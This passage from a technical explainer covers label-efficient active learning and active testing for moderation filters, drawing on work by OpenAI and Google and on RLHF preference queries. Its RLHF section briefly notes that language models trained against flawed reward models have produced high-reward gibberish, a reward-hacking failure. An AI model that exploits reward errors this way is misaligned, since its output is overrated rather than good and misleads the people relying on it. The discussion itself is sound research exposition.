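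In an experiment on telling handwritten 3s from 5s, this version requested fewer than a third of 2,000 labels and performed about as well as a classifier trained on all of them. A simpler version trained ten decision trees on the first tenth of the data and set $p$ by how much they disagreed, but never below 10%. It matched full training with 66% of the labels. Neither comparison includes a classifier trained on a random sample of the same size, so some of the reduction may have been possible only because the task required fewer than 2,000 labels.

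### Choosing which test samples to label

Active testing applies the idea to measurement. The model under test stays fixed, and the program picks the test samples whose labels give the most precise estimate of its loss. If the forum knew that comment A was the filter's only mistake in the pool of four, it could pick A with probability 1. With a single draw, A's weight would be 0.25, and the estimate would be exactly right after one label.

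Nobody knows the mistakes in advance, so Kossen and colleagues estimate them with a second model, the surrogate:

1. Train the surrogate on the original training data.
2. For each unlabelled test sample, use the surrogate's probabilities to work out the loss it expects from the model under test.
3. Draw a sample with a probability proportional to that expected loss, but never below a fixed minimum.
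4. Get the label, and record the model's loss and the LURE weight.
5. Retrain the surrogate on the new label if this is affordable, and repeat until the budget runs out.

Suppose the filter is 99% confident that a comment is harmless, but the surrogate gives "harmless" a probability of only 40%. The chance that the filter is wrong is then 60% by the surrogate's estimate and 1% by the filter's own. Sampling comments by the surrogate's estimate can therefore find errors the filter makes with high confidence, provided the surrogate doesn't make the same ones.

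The filter's own uncertainty is a poor guide to which test samples to label. When Kossen and colleagues trained an ordinary network on just 250 clothing pictures and drew test samples by its own entropy, the estimates were worse than when they drew samples at random. Using a random forest, a much simpler kind of model, as the surrogate gave the best estimates. With 50,000 training images and ensembles of networks as surrogates, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random testing on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, and about half as many on CIFAR-100. The networks' own entropy underestimated the loss on some confident mistakes by orders of magnitude, and the ensembles avoided most of these failures. Five small networks made a better surrogate than one large network, so variety seems to matter more than accuracy.

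Rules for choosing which samples to label for training don't work well for choosing test samples. BALD avoids samples with high label ambiguity because the model learns little from their labels. But the model still gets many of those samples wrong in use, so a test has to include them. In Kossen and colleagues' comparison, BALD's measure gave worse estimates than plain entropy.

In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) reduced the method's computation enough to use it on large language models. Their surrogate is a language model with a few labelled examples in its prompt, and they never retrain it. It can be smaller than the model under test, and one with 7 billion parameters worked well for a model ten times its size. They tested versions of Llama 2 from 2023 on four text-classification tasks, including hate speech, with up to 400 labels.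 Compared with choosing test examples to label at random, the median reduction in estimation error was 32%. Their stated measure is squared error, which is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so this is equivalent to needing about a third fewer labels.

The method failed for one combination of surrogate, model and dataset because of wrong labels. Of the 45 sentences in that dataset with the highest losses, 75% had an incorrect label. A strong surrogate is probably confident about a mislabeled sentence and so gives it a tiny chance of selection. If the program draws it, the wrong label produces a large loss, and the small chance gives that loss a large weight. The smaller surrogate did well on the same sentences. A forum that uses active testing should therefore have a second person check any label with both a high weight and a high loss.

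A project usually runs active testing only once, so it needs an idea of how far off its estimate might be. Berrada and colleagues draw many random samples from the weighted losses already collected and measure how much the average varies from sample to sample. In most runs, intervals calculated this way were about as reliable as intended once there were at least 100 labels, and less reliable before that.

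### Combining model labels with human labels

Sometimes the forum wants to know about its comments and not about its filter, for example what share of them are threats. Counting the filter's answers is cheap but repeats its mistakes. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, start from the model's predictions and use human labels to correct them:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( f(X_i) + \left(Y_i - f(X_i)\right) \frac{\xi_i}{\pi(X_i)} \right)$$

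$n$ is the number of comments, $f(X_i)$ is the filter's prediction for comment $i$ (1 for a threat, 0 for harmless) and $Y_i$ is the human label. $\pi(X_i)$ is the chance that the comment is sent to a person for labelling, and $\xi_i$ is 1 if it was sent and 0 if not. Unlabelled comments contribute only the filter's prediction. If the filter classified a comment as harmless, a moderator labelled it a threat and its chance of selection was 1%, the comment adds 100 to the sum, because it stands for about 100 similar ones. The estimate is unbiased even if the filter is inaccurate, but an inaccurate filter makes it less precise.

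The best chance of selection for a comment is proportional to the square root of its expected squared error. Kossen and colleagues instead draw in proportion to the expected loss itself, and the difference can matter. In the forum's two groups, the chances of error are 40% and 0.5%. The table shows three ways of drawing 1,000 labels to measure the filter's error rate, assuming that nothing distinguishes the errors within each group:

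| Chance of selection | Labels on doubtful comments | Labels on confident comments | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all comments | 20 | 980 | ±0.7 |
| Proportional to the chance of error | 620 | 380 | ±0.7 |
| Proportional to its square root | 154 | 846 | ±0.5 |

Sampling comments in proportion to their chance of error gains nothing here, while the square-root rule halves the number of labels needed for a given precision. Unlike a query rule for training, the square-root rule still selects mostly confident comments. The two sampling rules become the same when a surrogate model can identify which individual answers are wrong, which may be why Kossen and colleagues' rule did well in their tests.

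An overconfident model can badly distort the estimate. Suppose a comment has only a one in 10,000 chance of selection because the filter is confident about it. If it is selected and turns out to be a threat, its label adds 10,000 to the sum. In a set of 100,000 comments, that raises the estimated share of threats by ten percentage points. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix the rule with uniform random selection. In an even mix with a budget of 1,000 labels, every comment has at least a 0.5% chance of selection, so one label can't move the estimate by more than 0.2 percentage points.

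They compared active inference with two alternatives. "Classical" inference uses random labels and no model, while the other baseline combines the model's predictions with random labels. These are the shares of labels saved at equal precision:

| What they estimated | Saved against classical inference | Saved against predictions plus random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Joe Biden's messaging after the 2020 election | Over 85% | About 25% |
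| Approval of Donald Trump's messaging | Over 70% | About 25% |
| Relationship between age and income | About 80% | Over 60% |
| Relationship between two properties of proteins | Over 75% | 20–25% |

In three of the four cases, most of the saving came from using predictions rather than from choosing which items to label. For every 100 labels that classical inference needs to estimate Biden's approval, using predictions with randomly selected labels requires roughly 20, and choosing which items to label reduces this to 15.

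When a model was trained on only ten survey answers, using its uncertainty to choose which labels to collect could give less precise results than choosing at random. Updating the model after every 100 new answers fixed this, and it then needed about 30–35% fewer labels than random choice.

Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, look for the best mixture of the two kinds of selection instead of fixing it in advance. Their recommended mixture multiplies powers of the two chances:

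$$\pi_\rho(x) \propto \pi(x)^{1-\rho} \, \pi_{\text{random}}^{\rho}$$

Selection is based on the model's uncertainty when $\rho$ is 0 and is random when $\rho$ is 1. The program estimates the model's errors from labels collected at the start and picks the $\rho$ that should give the most precise result. It also allows for error in those estimates, so it picks a $\rho$ closer to 1 when there is little data.

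The tests covered political bias, politeness and misinformation, using labels and stated confidence from GPT-4o. Selection by stated confidence alone often gave wide margins of error because the model was overconfident. The mixture was essentially never worse than either pure method and sometimes much better than both. However, it depends on a setting for how wrong the error estimates might be, and a poor choice brings the mixture too close to one of the pure methods.

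These methods decide independently whether to label each comment, so the number of labels varies. If the average is 1,000, the total could easily be 940 or 1,060. Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, remove this variation with a technique from survey research. In principle, the program adjusts the comments' chances of selection, then repeats the whole draw until it contains exactly 1,000 comments. The adjustment keeps each comment's overall chance of selection as intended. They prove that in large samples this never makes the estimate less precise, and it helps most when the model's predictions are poorly calibrated. They also find that if the model is very bad, simple random selection can do better than both the independent and the fixed-size methods.

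### How much choosing saves

Theory sets a limit on the savings in training. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that for some problems, any active method needs a number of labels of at least the order of

$$\frac{d\,\eta^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

where $d$ measures the flexibility of the classifier, $\eta$ is the error rate of the best possible one and $\epsilon$ is how close to it the result should be. The corresponding number for random labels is $d\,\eta/\epsilon^2$. On such problems, choosing can therefore save at most a factor of about $1/\eta$, ignoring constants. If even the best filter would disagree with moderators on 20% of comments, that is a factor of five. If it would disagree on 1%, the factor is 100. The tasks with the most label ambiguity thus have the least to gain in these worst cases.

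The measured savings vary with the purpose of the labels as well as the method:

| Source | Purpose of the labels | Comparison | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beygelzimer and colleagues | Training a digit classifier | Labelling everything | Over 67%, or 34% with the simpler version |
| Kossen and colleagues | Testing image classifiers | Random test labels | About 75%, or 50% on CIFAR-100 |
| Berrada and colleagues | Testing language models | Random test labels | About a third |
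| Zrnic and Candès | Estimating facts about a population | Random labels plus predictions | 20–25%, or over 60% for age and income |

Label savings are harder to predict in training. Karamcheti and colleagues, Bae and colleagues and the 2026 study of tabular models all found that random choice sometimes does about as well as uncertainty sampling, or better. Savings are more dependable in testing because the weights keep the estimate unbiased and some randomness in the selection limits the damage from bad confidence scores.

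In a fair comparison, both methods use the same seed set, number of labels and training procedure, and are tested on the same random samples. The comparison also needs several runs with different seed sets, since one lucky set can decide the result. Detecting a small gain takes a large test set. Suppose two filters disagree on 50 of 1,000 test comments, and the new one is right on 30 of those and the old one on 20. The new filter leads by one percentage point, but the 95% margin of error is 1.4 points, so the forum couldn't tell which filter is better. At the same rates, it would need about 1,900 comments to bring the margin down to one point.

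The overall saving also depends on the number of test labels. If choosing which examples to label reduces the training labels from 2,000 to 1,000, but the forum also needs 1,000 random test labels, the total falls from 3,000 to 2,000, a saving of a third rather than half. Trying out three query rules on new data would use more labels than it saved.

### Using the labels for another model

Lowell and colleagues, cited by Farquhar and colleagues, warn that active learning ties a dataset to the algorithm that selected it, even though datasets often remain in use longer than algorithms. For example, half the posts that the forum's first filter selected for labeling may have been sarcastic jokes. A newer language model may classify those easily but need labels on coded threats, which the first filter never selected because it confidently called them harmless. A random training set of the same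 size wouldn't have this bias towards one model's weaknesses.

The forum can limit the damage by recording the chance of selection with every label. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that researchers can put data gathered with known probabilities into new datasets and use them to test other algorithms. The LURE weights depend only on how the program drew the samples, so they give an unbiased error estimate for any model that didn't train on those labels. The estimate may be imprecise if most of the new model's mistakes are on comments that had a small chance of selection.

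The forum can choose a test set for several models without using any of those models. Berrada and colleagues found that the surrogate's entropy alone was enough to pick good test samples for a larger model. In their other experiments, older Llama models were useful surrogates for testing the newer Gemma 3, so the forum may not need a new surrogate when it replaces a filter.

### When to stop

The most common stopping rule in Romberg and colleagues' survey is to stop when the money runs out. This can end a project just before uncertainty sampling starts to help. A forum that can afford only a few hundred labels should choose a query rule suited to that budget from the start.

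Another rule is to stop when accuracy on a test set no longer improves. Suppose each round raises accuracy by 0.3 points, and the filters before and after a round disagree on 3% of comments. With 1,000 test comments, the test will show no gain in about 30% of rounds because of chance. A forum that stops at the first round without a measured gain has a 97% chance of stopping within ten rounds, even though ten rounds would improve the filter by three points. Waiting for several rounds in a row without a measured gain helps, as does comparing the latest filter with one from five rounds earlier. Because these checks use the test set to decide when to stop, the final error estimate should come from a new random sample of labeled comments.

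Stopping rules based on confidence need no test labels. The forum might stop labeling when the filter is at least 90% confident about every comment left in the pool. An overconfident filter meets this condition too early. Zrnic and Candès had a related problem when their program chose labels one at a time. If the model's uncertainty estimates stayed low, the program left part of its labeling budget unused. They made the program use up the accumulated budget at regular intervals, regardless of those estimates.

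The forum could also stop when new labels no longer change the filter's answers. This shows that the current query rule has stopped finding useful examples to label, but a whole group of errors may remain undiscovered. Small batches can also make the forum stop too early, since ten new labels will rarely change much in a filter trained on 5,000. The forum should compare filters that are several hundred labels apart, and try a batch of random or group-wise samples before it stops.

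A random audit tests the error rate directly. If the forum wants to be 95% sure that fewer than 1% of the filter's answers are wrong, it can stop after checking 299 random comments in a row without finding an error. But if it repeats this audit with new comments after each of ten rounds, and the true error rate stays at 1%, the filter has a 40% chance of passing at least once by luck. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the forum can limit the risk in each audit to 0.5%, which requires about 530 comments in a row without an error.

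## Building a filter for rare harmful content

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, built a real filter for harmful content. The filter checks what people type into the company's language models and what the models write back, and gives each text eight scores. Five are for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and three are for severe kinds: sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and graphic violence.

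Harmful text was rare in this traffic. About 0.04% of sampled prompts involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. Annotators would have to read nearly 600,000 randomly sampled prompts to find 100 hateful threats.

### Three ways into the labelling queue

OpenAI took its first examples from public datasets. For categories that these barely covered, such as self-harm, GPT-3 wrote some. A template asked for, say, a forum post about self-harm, and a program filled in the narrator, the date and a random word such as "camera" to make the posts differ. Each round of labelling then went like this:

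1. Draw a large random sample of real traffic, mask personal details and score every text with the latest filter.
2. Select texts in three parallel ways: some at random, some at random from those scoring above a threshold in a category, and some because their score in a category is closest to 0.5.
3. Combine the three selections and reweight them to make the result more varied.

The second selection can catch harmless texts that the filter confidently flags. Only the random selection can pick up a harmful text with a score near zero, and it is unlikely to find one from the rarest categories. If OpenAI chose 200 of the 2,000 texts in a labeling round at random, there would be about a 3% chance that they included even one hateful threat. Markov and colleagues don't give the actual proportions, which they changed over time.

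The reweighting groups texts by their metadata and gives each group a weight proportional to the square root of its size. Suppose the groups are apps that use OpenAI's models, and one app has 10,000 candidate texts while another has 100. With 1,000 labels to share, proportional sampling would give the small app about 10, and the square-root rule would give it about 91. This keeps one busy app from filling the queue. However, the random texts no longer represent the traffic after reweighting, so a team needs to record the weights to estimate an error rate from them.

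### Auditing the labels

Markov and colleagues first checked their annotators on random samples, and found that agreement with an auditor said little about quality. An annotator who marked every text as safe would agree with the auditor on more than 99.9% of self-harm labels, because so few texts involve self-harm. They switched to auditing 20 texts per category: ten that annotators had labelled as harmful, and ten to which the filter gave a probability above 50%. The first ten reveal false alarms and the second ten reveal harmful texts that annotators missed. They then calculated an F1 score, treating the auditor's answers as correct:

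$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of texts that both the annotator and the auditor call harmful, $FP$ is the number that only the annotator calls harmful, and $FN$ is the number that only the auditor calls harmful. If these are 13, 2 and 2, the score is 0.87. A separate score for each category shows which instructions need improvement. Regular meetings about disputed cases then led to clearer definitions and more examples.

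With only 20 texts, one changed answer can move the score by several points, so a single audit is a weak basis for judging an annotator. The audit also misses any harmful text that both the annotator and the filter label as safe.

The team also checked for wrong labels already in the training data. They split the data in two, trained a model on each half, and had each model score the half it hadn't seen. A program flagged texts where the model's prediction didn't match the label. People then audited a random portion of the flagged texts, and if more than 30% of those labels were wrong, annotators relabelled all the flagged texts. This should work well for scattered mistakes, but if annotators have misread an instruction in the same way throughout, both models will learn the mistake and the program won't flag it.

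### What the selection found

To test the selection, Markov and colleagues ran the same training procedure twice, once with the three-way mixture and once with random choice. Both runs began with 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, the current filter scored 500,000 texts from real traffic, and annotators labelled about 2,000 of them. These are the shares of selected texts that fell into each category:

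| Category | Random choice | Mixture | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17.1 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 |
| At least one category | 3.4% | 40% | 12 |

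At these rates, 6,000 random labels would include about two hateful threats, while the mixture would find about 40. The filter also improved more with the mixture in every category, as measured by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). AUPRC is high when a filter can find most harmful texts with few false alarms, and is 1 for a perfect filter.

The AUPRC results for the rarest categories warrant some caution. The team measured them on about 5,500 texts from real traffic. A random sample of that size would contain roughly two hateful threats and five cases of self-harm, far too few to compare two filters. If the team instead chose texts to include more harmful ones, the scores don't directly measure performance on ordinary traffic.

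### How much was due to uncertainty sampling

The experiment compares the whole mixture with random choice, so it can't separate the effect of uncertainty sampling from that of picking high-scoring texts. Picking high-scoring texts could account for the 40% by itself. If 43% of the labels went to high-scoring texts, nine in ten of which were harmful, and the rest went to random texts, about 40% of all the labelled texts would be harmful even with no uncertainty sampling. Markov and colleagues acknowledge that their strategy was simple and that they had not yet compared it with others.

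*TAR on Social Media* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) compared choosing texts to label at random, choosing those with the most uncertain predictions, and choosing those scored most likely to be harmful. It used 115,737 Wikipedia discussion comments and 61,232 exchanges from the question-and-answer site ASKfm, all already labeled. Each run started with one harmful and one harmless example and added 100 or 200 labels per round. The study measured how many texts people would have to read to find 80% of the harmful ones, counting both training labels and later review.

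For personal attacks, which made up 13% of the Wikipedia comments, uncertainty sampling clearly required the least human review. Random sampling found too few attacks, while choosing the highest scores found too many similar ones. In typical categories with a prevalence below 2%, uncertainty sampling and choosing the highest scores performed about equally well. A filter for something rare seldom gives any text a high score. If no score exceeds 0.5, the highest scores are also the closest to 0.5, so both rules pick the same texts. Two of OpenAI's three selections may therefore have overlapped for its rarest categories, at least early on. However, Yang and colleagues used a simple classifier based on word counts, and a pretrained language model may give high scores sooner.

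Finding more harmful texts doesn't guarantee a better filter. In *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Silcock and Löwe (2026) trained a small pretrained language model to detect hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.3% of a collection of social media comments. To imitate a keyword search, which tends to find only one part of a category, they started with 50 harmless comments and 50 that were hateful toward Muslims. They then added 100 labels in each of ten rounds, and repeated the experiment 25 times. Least confidence selected 69 hateful comments on average, compared with an expected total of around ten for random choice, but its final classifier detected only 2% of the hate speech against other religions, compared with 17% for random choice.

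They ran a similar test on news articles, where the classifier had to find world news and sport but the seed set contained no sport. The columns headed "missing group" give the share of test items the final classifier found in the groups left out of the seed set:

| Query rule | News: F1 | News: missing group | Hate speech: F1 | Hate speech: missing group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.41 | 56% | 0.13 | 17% |
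| Least confidence | 0.73 | 90% | 0.06 | 2% |
| BALD | 0.68 | 87% | 0.10 | 9% |
| BADGE | 0.71 | 91% | 0.12 | 10% |
| Core-set | 0.69 | 90% | 0.10 | 16% |
| Discriminative | 0.63 | 91% | 0.16 | 55% |

The discriminative rule in the last row trains a second classifier to distinguish labelled comments from unlabelled ones. It selects the comments that this classifier scores as most likely to be unlabelled, because they are least like the comments already labelled. It picks five at a time and retrains the second classifier after each five, so that the batch doesn't fill up with near-copies. Of the 101 hateful comments it found, 94 were aimed at the missing religions.

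Silcock and Löwe suggest that uncertainty sampling failed because the classifier was confident that hate speech against other religions was harmless. On the news articles, a few labelled sports stories were enough to teach the classifier the missing group. Their explanation is incomplete, because least confidence also found only 10% of the hate speech against Muslims, compared with 49% for random choice. The method did worse than random choice even when the seed set included all the religions.

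OpenAI's filter started with 6,000 seed examples instead of 100, so this result may not carry over to it. The result is still a good reason to keep random selection in the mixture, and to judge a query rule by how well the resulting filter works instead of how much harmful text the rule finds. With every rule, at least four in five comments that the final classifier flagged as hate speech against a religion were false alarms.

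### Errors the filter made with confidence

An early version of OpenAI's filter classified the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. It made the same mistake with "all immigrants.", probably because 17 of the 21 training examples containing those words were harmful. Before each release, staff tried to break the filter by hand, a practice called red-teaming. They found that "#" raised the score for hate. Many of the hateful training examples were tweets from academic datasets, so the filter had probably learned to associate hashtags with hate. It also gave high scores for hate and violence to texts containing words such as "black", whether they were about people or cats.

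More uncertainty sampling would probably not have found these errors, because the scores were far from 0.5. The high-score selection could have found them if the sample had included such texts. But most real prompts were long, so a two-word phrase may rarely have appeared on its own.

Another way to find such shortcuts is to delete words from a training example one at a time while the filter's score stays above 0.8. The words left are the ones the filter relies on. On average, this reduced examples from 722 characters to 16. About 97% of the fragments seemed truly unsafe, judging by other companies' filters and lists of keywords. People reviewed the other 3%, labelled them and added them to the training data.

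To weaken the link between groups and hate, the team wrote sentence templates such as "[subject] is selfish". With an ethnic group as the subject the sentence is hateful, and with "black blanket" it is harmless, so neither the group's name nor the insult is enough by itself. This produced 69,000 examples. The table shows AUPRC on real traffic as the team added data:

| Training data | Hate | Hateful threats | Self-harm | Graphic violence |
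|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public examples | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Plus 69,000 synthetic examples | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Plus 60,000 labelled texts from real traffic | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The synthetic examples were designed to help the filter detect hate, and they did, but labels on real traffic helped much more in every category. Adding a large amount of synthetic text without checking its labels made the filter worse.

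Commercial filters still used these shortcuts two years later. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to the moderation services of OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Google's sister company Jigsaw during 2024. The services often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. OpenAI's and Amazon's did slightly better than the others. On a collection of posts with many indirect insults and stereotypes, OpenAI's filter missed 53% of the hateful posts and wrongly flagged 9% of the non-hateful ones. On a collection of short, explicit posts, it missed only 9% but wrongly flagged 41%. Half the posts in each collection were hateful, so these figures don't predict what share of flags would be wrong on a real forum. They do suggest that a forum most needs human labels for threats without obvious keywords.

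### OpenAI's later filters

OpenAI replaced the filter in September 2024 with one built on GPT-4o, which handles images as well as text. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) reports better results in 98% of 40 languages tested, and scores that better match the probability of a violation. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (June 2026) still lists active learning as part of building the training data, along with real traffic, expert annotation and synthetic examples, but doesn't specify the query rules or how much each contributes.

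The June document and the 2022 paper both report AUPRC on a test set that OpenAI has released publicly. Between the two filters, AUPRC rose from 0.62 to 0.83 for harassment and from 0.74 to 0.88 for violence. It stayed at 0.79–0.80 for hate and fell slightly for hateful threats, from 0.73 to 0.71. Small changes in the category definitions could explain part of this, but hate speech detection seems to have been harder to improve.

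Newer models can apply a written policy without any labelled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two such models, which developers can download and give their own rules. A forum could change its definition of a threat in an afternoon without retraining the model. But OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can be more accurate, and they are much cheaper to run. In areas such as self-harm, the company uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant texts and a larger model to review them. Texts that the small classifier confidently dismisses never reach the larger model, so the small one still needs good training data.

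A query rule with a fixed threshold also needs checking whenever the provider updates the filter. In its current developer guide, OpenAI warns that rules based on the filter's scores may need recalibration over time.

### Google's pairs of conflicting ads

OpenAI's experiment changed only how examples were selected, while Google's experiment on ads also changed the annotators. In Google's loop, described earlier, experts judge pairs of similar ads to which a language model has given opposite labels. If there are too many pairs for the budget, the experts start with those that cover more of the data. The loop stops when the model's labels match the experts' as well as the experts' labels match each other, or when the model stops improving. The model always stopped improving first, after five or six rounds.

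Krause and Chang tried this with two of Google's smaller models, Gemini Nano-1 with 1.8 billion parameters and Nano-2 with 3.25 billion, on an easier and a harder task. Agreement is on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance:

| Model | Task | Trained on 100,000 crowd labels | Trained on 250–450 expert labels | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano-1 | Easier | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Nano-2 | Easier | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
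| Nano-1 | Harder | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Nano-2 | Harder | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

Nano-1 did about as well with the expert labels as without them, using a tiny fraction of the data. Nano-2 improved on both tasks but was still far below the experts. Krause and Chang say that larger production models have used up to 10,000 times less data without losing quality, but they give no detailed results for these models.

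Unlike OpenAI's mixture, this method can't have succeeded by finding more violations. About 5% of the crowdworkers' 100,000 labels were violations, or roughly 5,000, while the expert sets had between 100 and 180. That leaves three explanations: the chosen ads were more informative, violations made up a larger share of them (40%), or the labels were better. Crowdworkers' agreement with the experts was only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. Those figures come from the borderline ads, so the crowd's labels were probably better on ordinary ads.

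Two more training sets would separate the explanations. In one, experts would label a few hundred random ads, and in the other, crowdworkers would label the chosen pairs. If the experts' random ads worked nearly as well as their chosen ones, a forum should spend its money on better annotators rather than a clever query rule. Krause and Chang believe both matter, and say the method needs expert agreement above 0.8 to beat crowd labels reliably. The exact cut-off is doubtful, because expert agreement on their harder task was just 0.78 and Nano-2 still improved on that task.

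### Starting from known offensive ads

Another Google team searched for rare cases by their similarity to known ones, without using a filter's confidence. In *Enhancing User Safety*, Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026) wanted to catch ads that become offensive next to a particular search. For example, an ad for a "Night Out Dress" is harmless by itself but inappropriate for someone looking for a dress for an eight-year-old's graduation. Such pairs are so rare that raters struggled to stay focused while reading a stream of harmless ones.

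The team began with ads that people had labelled as offensive and linked each ad to others with similar images and landing pages. A method called label propagation then spread the label along these links. In its basic form, each unlabelled ad $i$ repeatedly takes the weighted average of its neighbours' scores:

$$f_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij} f_j}{\sum_j w_{ij}}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the similarity between ads $i$ and $j$, and $f_j$ is 1 for a known offensive ad and 0 for a known harmless one. An ad with a similarity of 0.9 to an offensive ad and 0.3 to a harmless one gets a score of 0.75. The team added ads that scored above a threshold to the list of suspects, then used this list to find borderline pairs of searches and ads. It drew these pairs from both ads that users had seen and ads that existing filters had rejected.

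People labelled several thousand of the pairs, and their labels helped train a large Gemini model. That model then labelled millions more pairs to train a small model fast enough to run on live searches. In a live trial, the small model cut the number of offensive pairs shown by more than 80% compared with the previous filter, with no increase in false alarms.

Much of that gain may come from the large model rather than the search for similar ads. The previous filter was a simple model trained only on human labels, and Kumar and colleagues report no trial without the similarity search. The judge in the live trial was also a Gemini model. The team gave it a different structure from the model that supplied the training labels, to make shared errors less likely. Experts who settled disputed cases agreed with the judge more often than with the human specialists, but two models from the same family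 could still miss the same kind of ad.

Similarity search can find an ad that the current filter classifies as harmless with high confidence, if its picture resembles that of a known offensive ad. It would miss a new kind of offensive ad that resembles none of them. The discriminative rule that Silcock and Löwe tested selects the examples least like the labelled ones, so it tends to find unfamiliar ads and miss variants of known ones. A forum could use similarity search to collect variants of threats that users have reported, and the discriminative rule to look for threats that nobody has reported yet.

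## Choosing which preferences to ask people about

Unlike a filter's answers, many of the things people want from a language model have no single right version. Suppose the forum wants a model to write messages that explain to users why a moderator removed their comments. Moderators would struggle to score these messages consistently, but they could easily read two and pick the better one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, also found it much easier to get consistent comparisons from people than consistent scores. A reward model trained on these choices can score any message, and its scores guide the training of the model that writes the messages. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

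### From choices to rewards

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If messages A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a person picks A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A has a reward of 2 and the other option has a reward of 1, people should pick A 73% of the time. If A's reward is 4 instead, they should pick it 95% of the time. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so rewards of 102 and 101 also give 73%.

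The penalty for each comparison in training is $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability the reward model gave to the person's choice. If the model gives A a 73% chance and a moderator picks A, the penalty is 0.31. If the moderator picks B, the penalty is 1.31, and training raises B's reward and lowers A's.

The forum can then train the writing model without a moderator present. The model writes messages, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring messages more likely. The usual goal is to maximise

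$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $x$ is the case, $y$ the message, $\pi$ the writing model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ its original version. The KL term measures how far the writing model's probabilities have moved from the original ones, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for moving. A common shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the writing model on the comparisons themselves.

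### How asking about pairs changes the loop

Sixteen messages about the same case make 120 possible pairs, and the query rule selects which pair to ask about. Uncertainty about the messages' rewards doesn't always make the comparison between them uncertain. If one reward model scores two messages 2 and 1 while another scores them 7 and 6, the models disagree widely about each message, but both give the first a 73% chance of being preferred.

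The pool of possible comparisons also isn't fixed. In *ActiveDPO* (2025), the latest version of the model writes new answers in every round, and the query rule chooses among them. Christiano and colleagues tested collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. On Pong, a video game in which two players hit a ball back and forth, their program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early comparisons.

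Errors in a reward model also become more harmful during the training that follows, because a message can get a high reward by being good or by being overrated. Suppose 1,000 messages are equally good, and the reward model's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring message will typically be overrated by about 3.2. By the Bradley–Terry formula, people should choose it over an average message 96% of the time, but they would choose it only half the time. Reinforcement learning makes these overrated messages more common. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, note that language models trained this way have produced gibberish with high rewards. The KL penalty limits the problem, but it can also hold back real improvement.

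### Which pairs to ask about

Most query rules use an ensemble of reward models to estimate how uncertain each comparison is. Suppose the ensemble gives these results for three pairs of messages:

| Pair | Estimated reward gap | Plausible range of the gap | Chance that people pick the first message |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 to 5 | 73% to 99% |
| B | 0.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 | 38% to 82% |
| C | 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.3 | 48% to 57% |

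Choosing the pair closest to a tie selects C, although the ensemble's estimates of its gap already vary little. Pair A is selected if the criterion is the widest range of estimated gaps, but its first message is better throughout that range. Measuring disagreement about people's choices, as Christiano and colleagues do, favours B, where the predictions differ by 44 percentage points.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, also favour pairs like B. They argue that the informative pairs are those whose winner is still in doubt, so they score each pair by its margin of error minus the size of its estimated gap. B scores 0.5, C scores 0.1 and A scores −1. They prove that this can save many labels when a few comparisons are much closer than the rest. In their example, all but one of $d$ unrelated comparisons have a gap of 1, and the other has a small gap $\epsilon$.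 To identify every winner, a rule that only reduces the widest margin of error needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels, while theirs needs on the order of $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. For 100 comparisons and a small gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Identifying the better message in every pair may not be worth the labels, though. When two messages have a gap of 0.1, people choose the better one only 52.5% of the time. The forum would need about 1,500 labels to identify it from that pair alone, and sending users the slightly worse message would do almost no harm.

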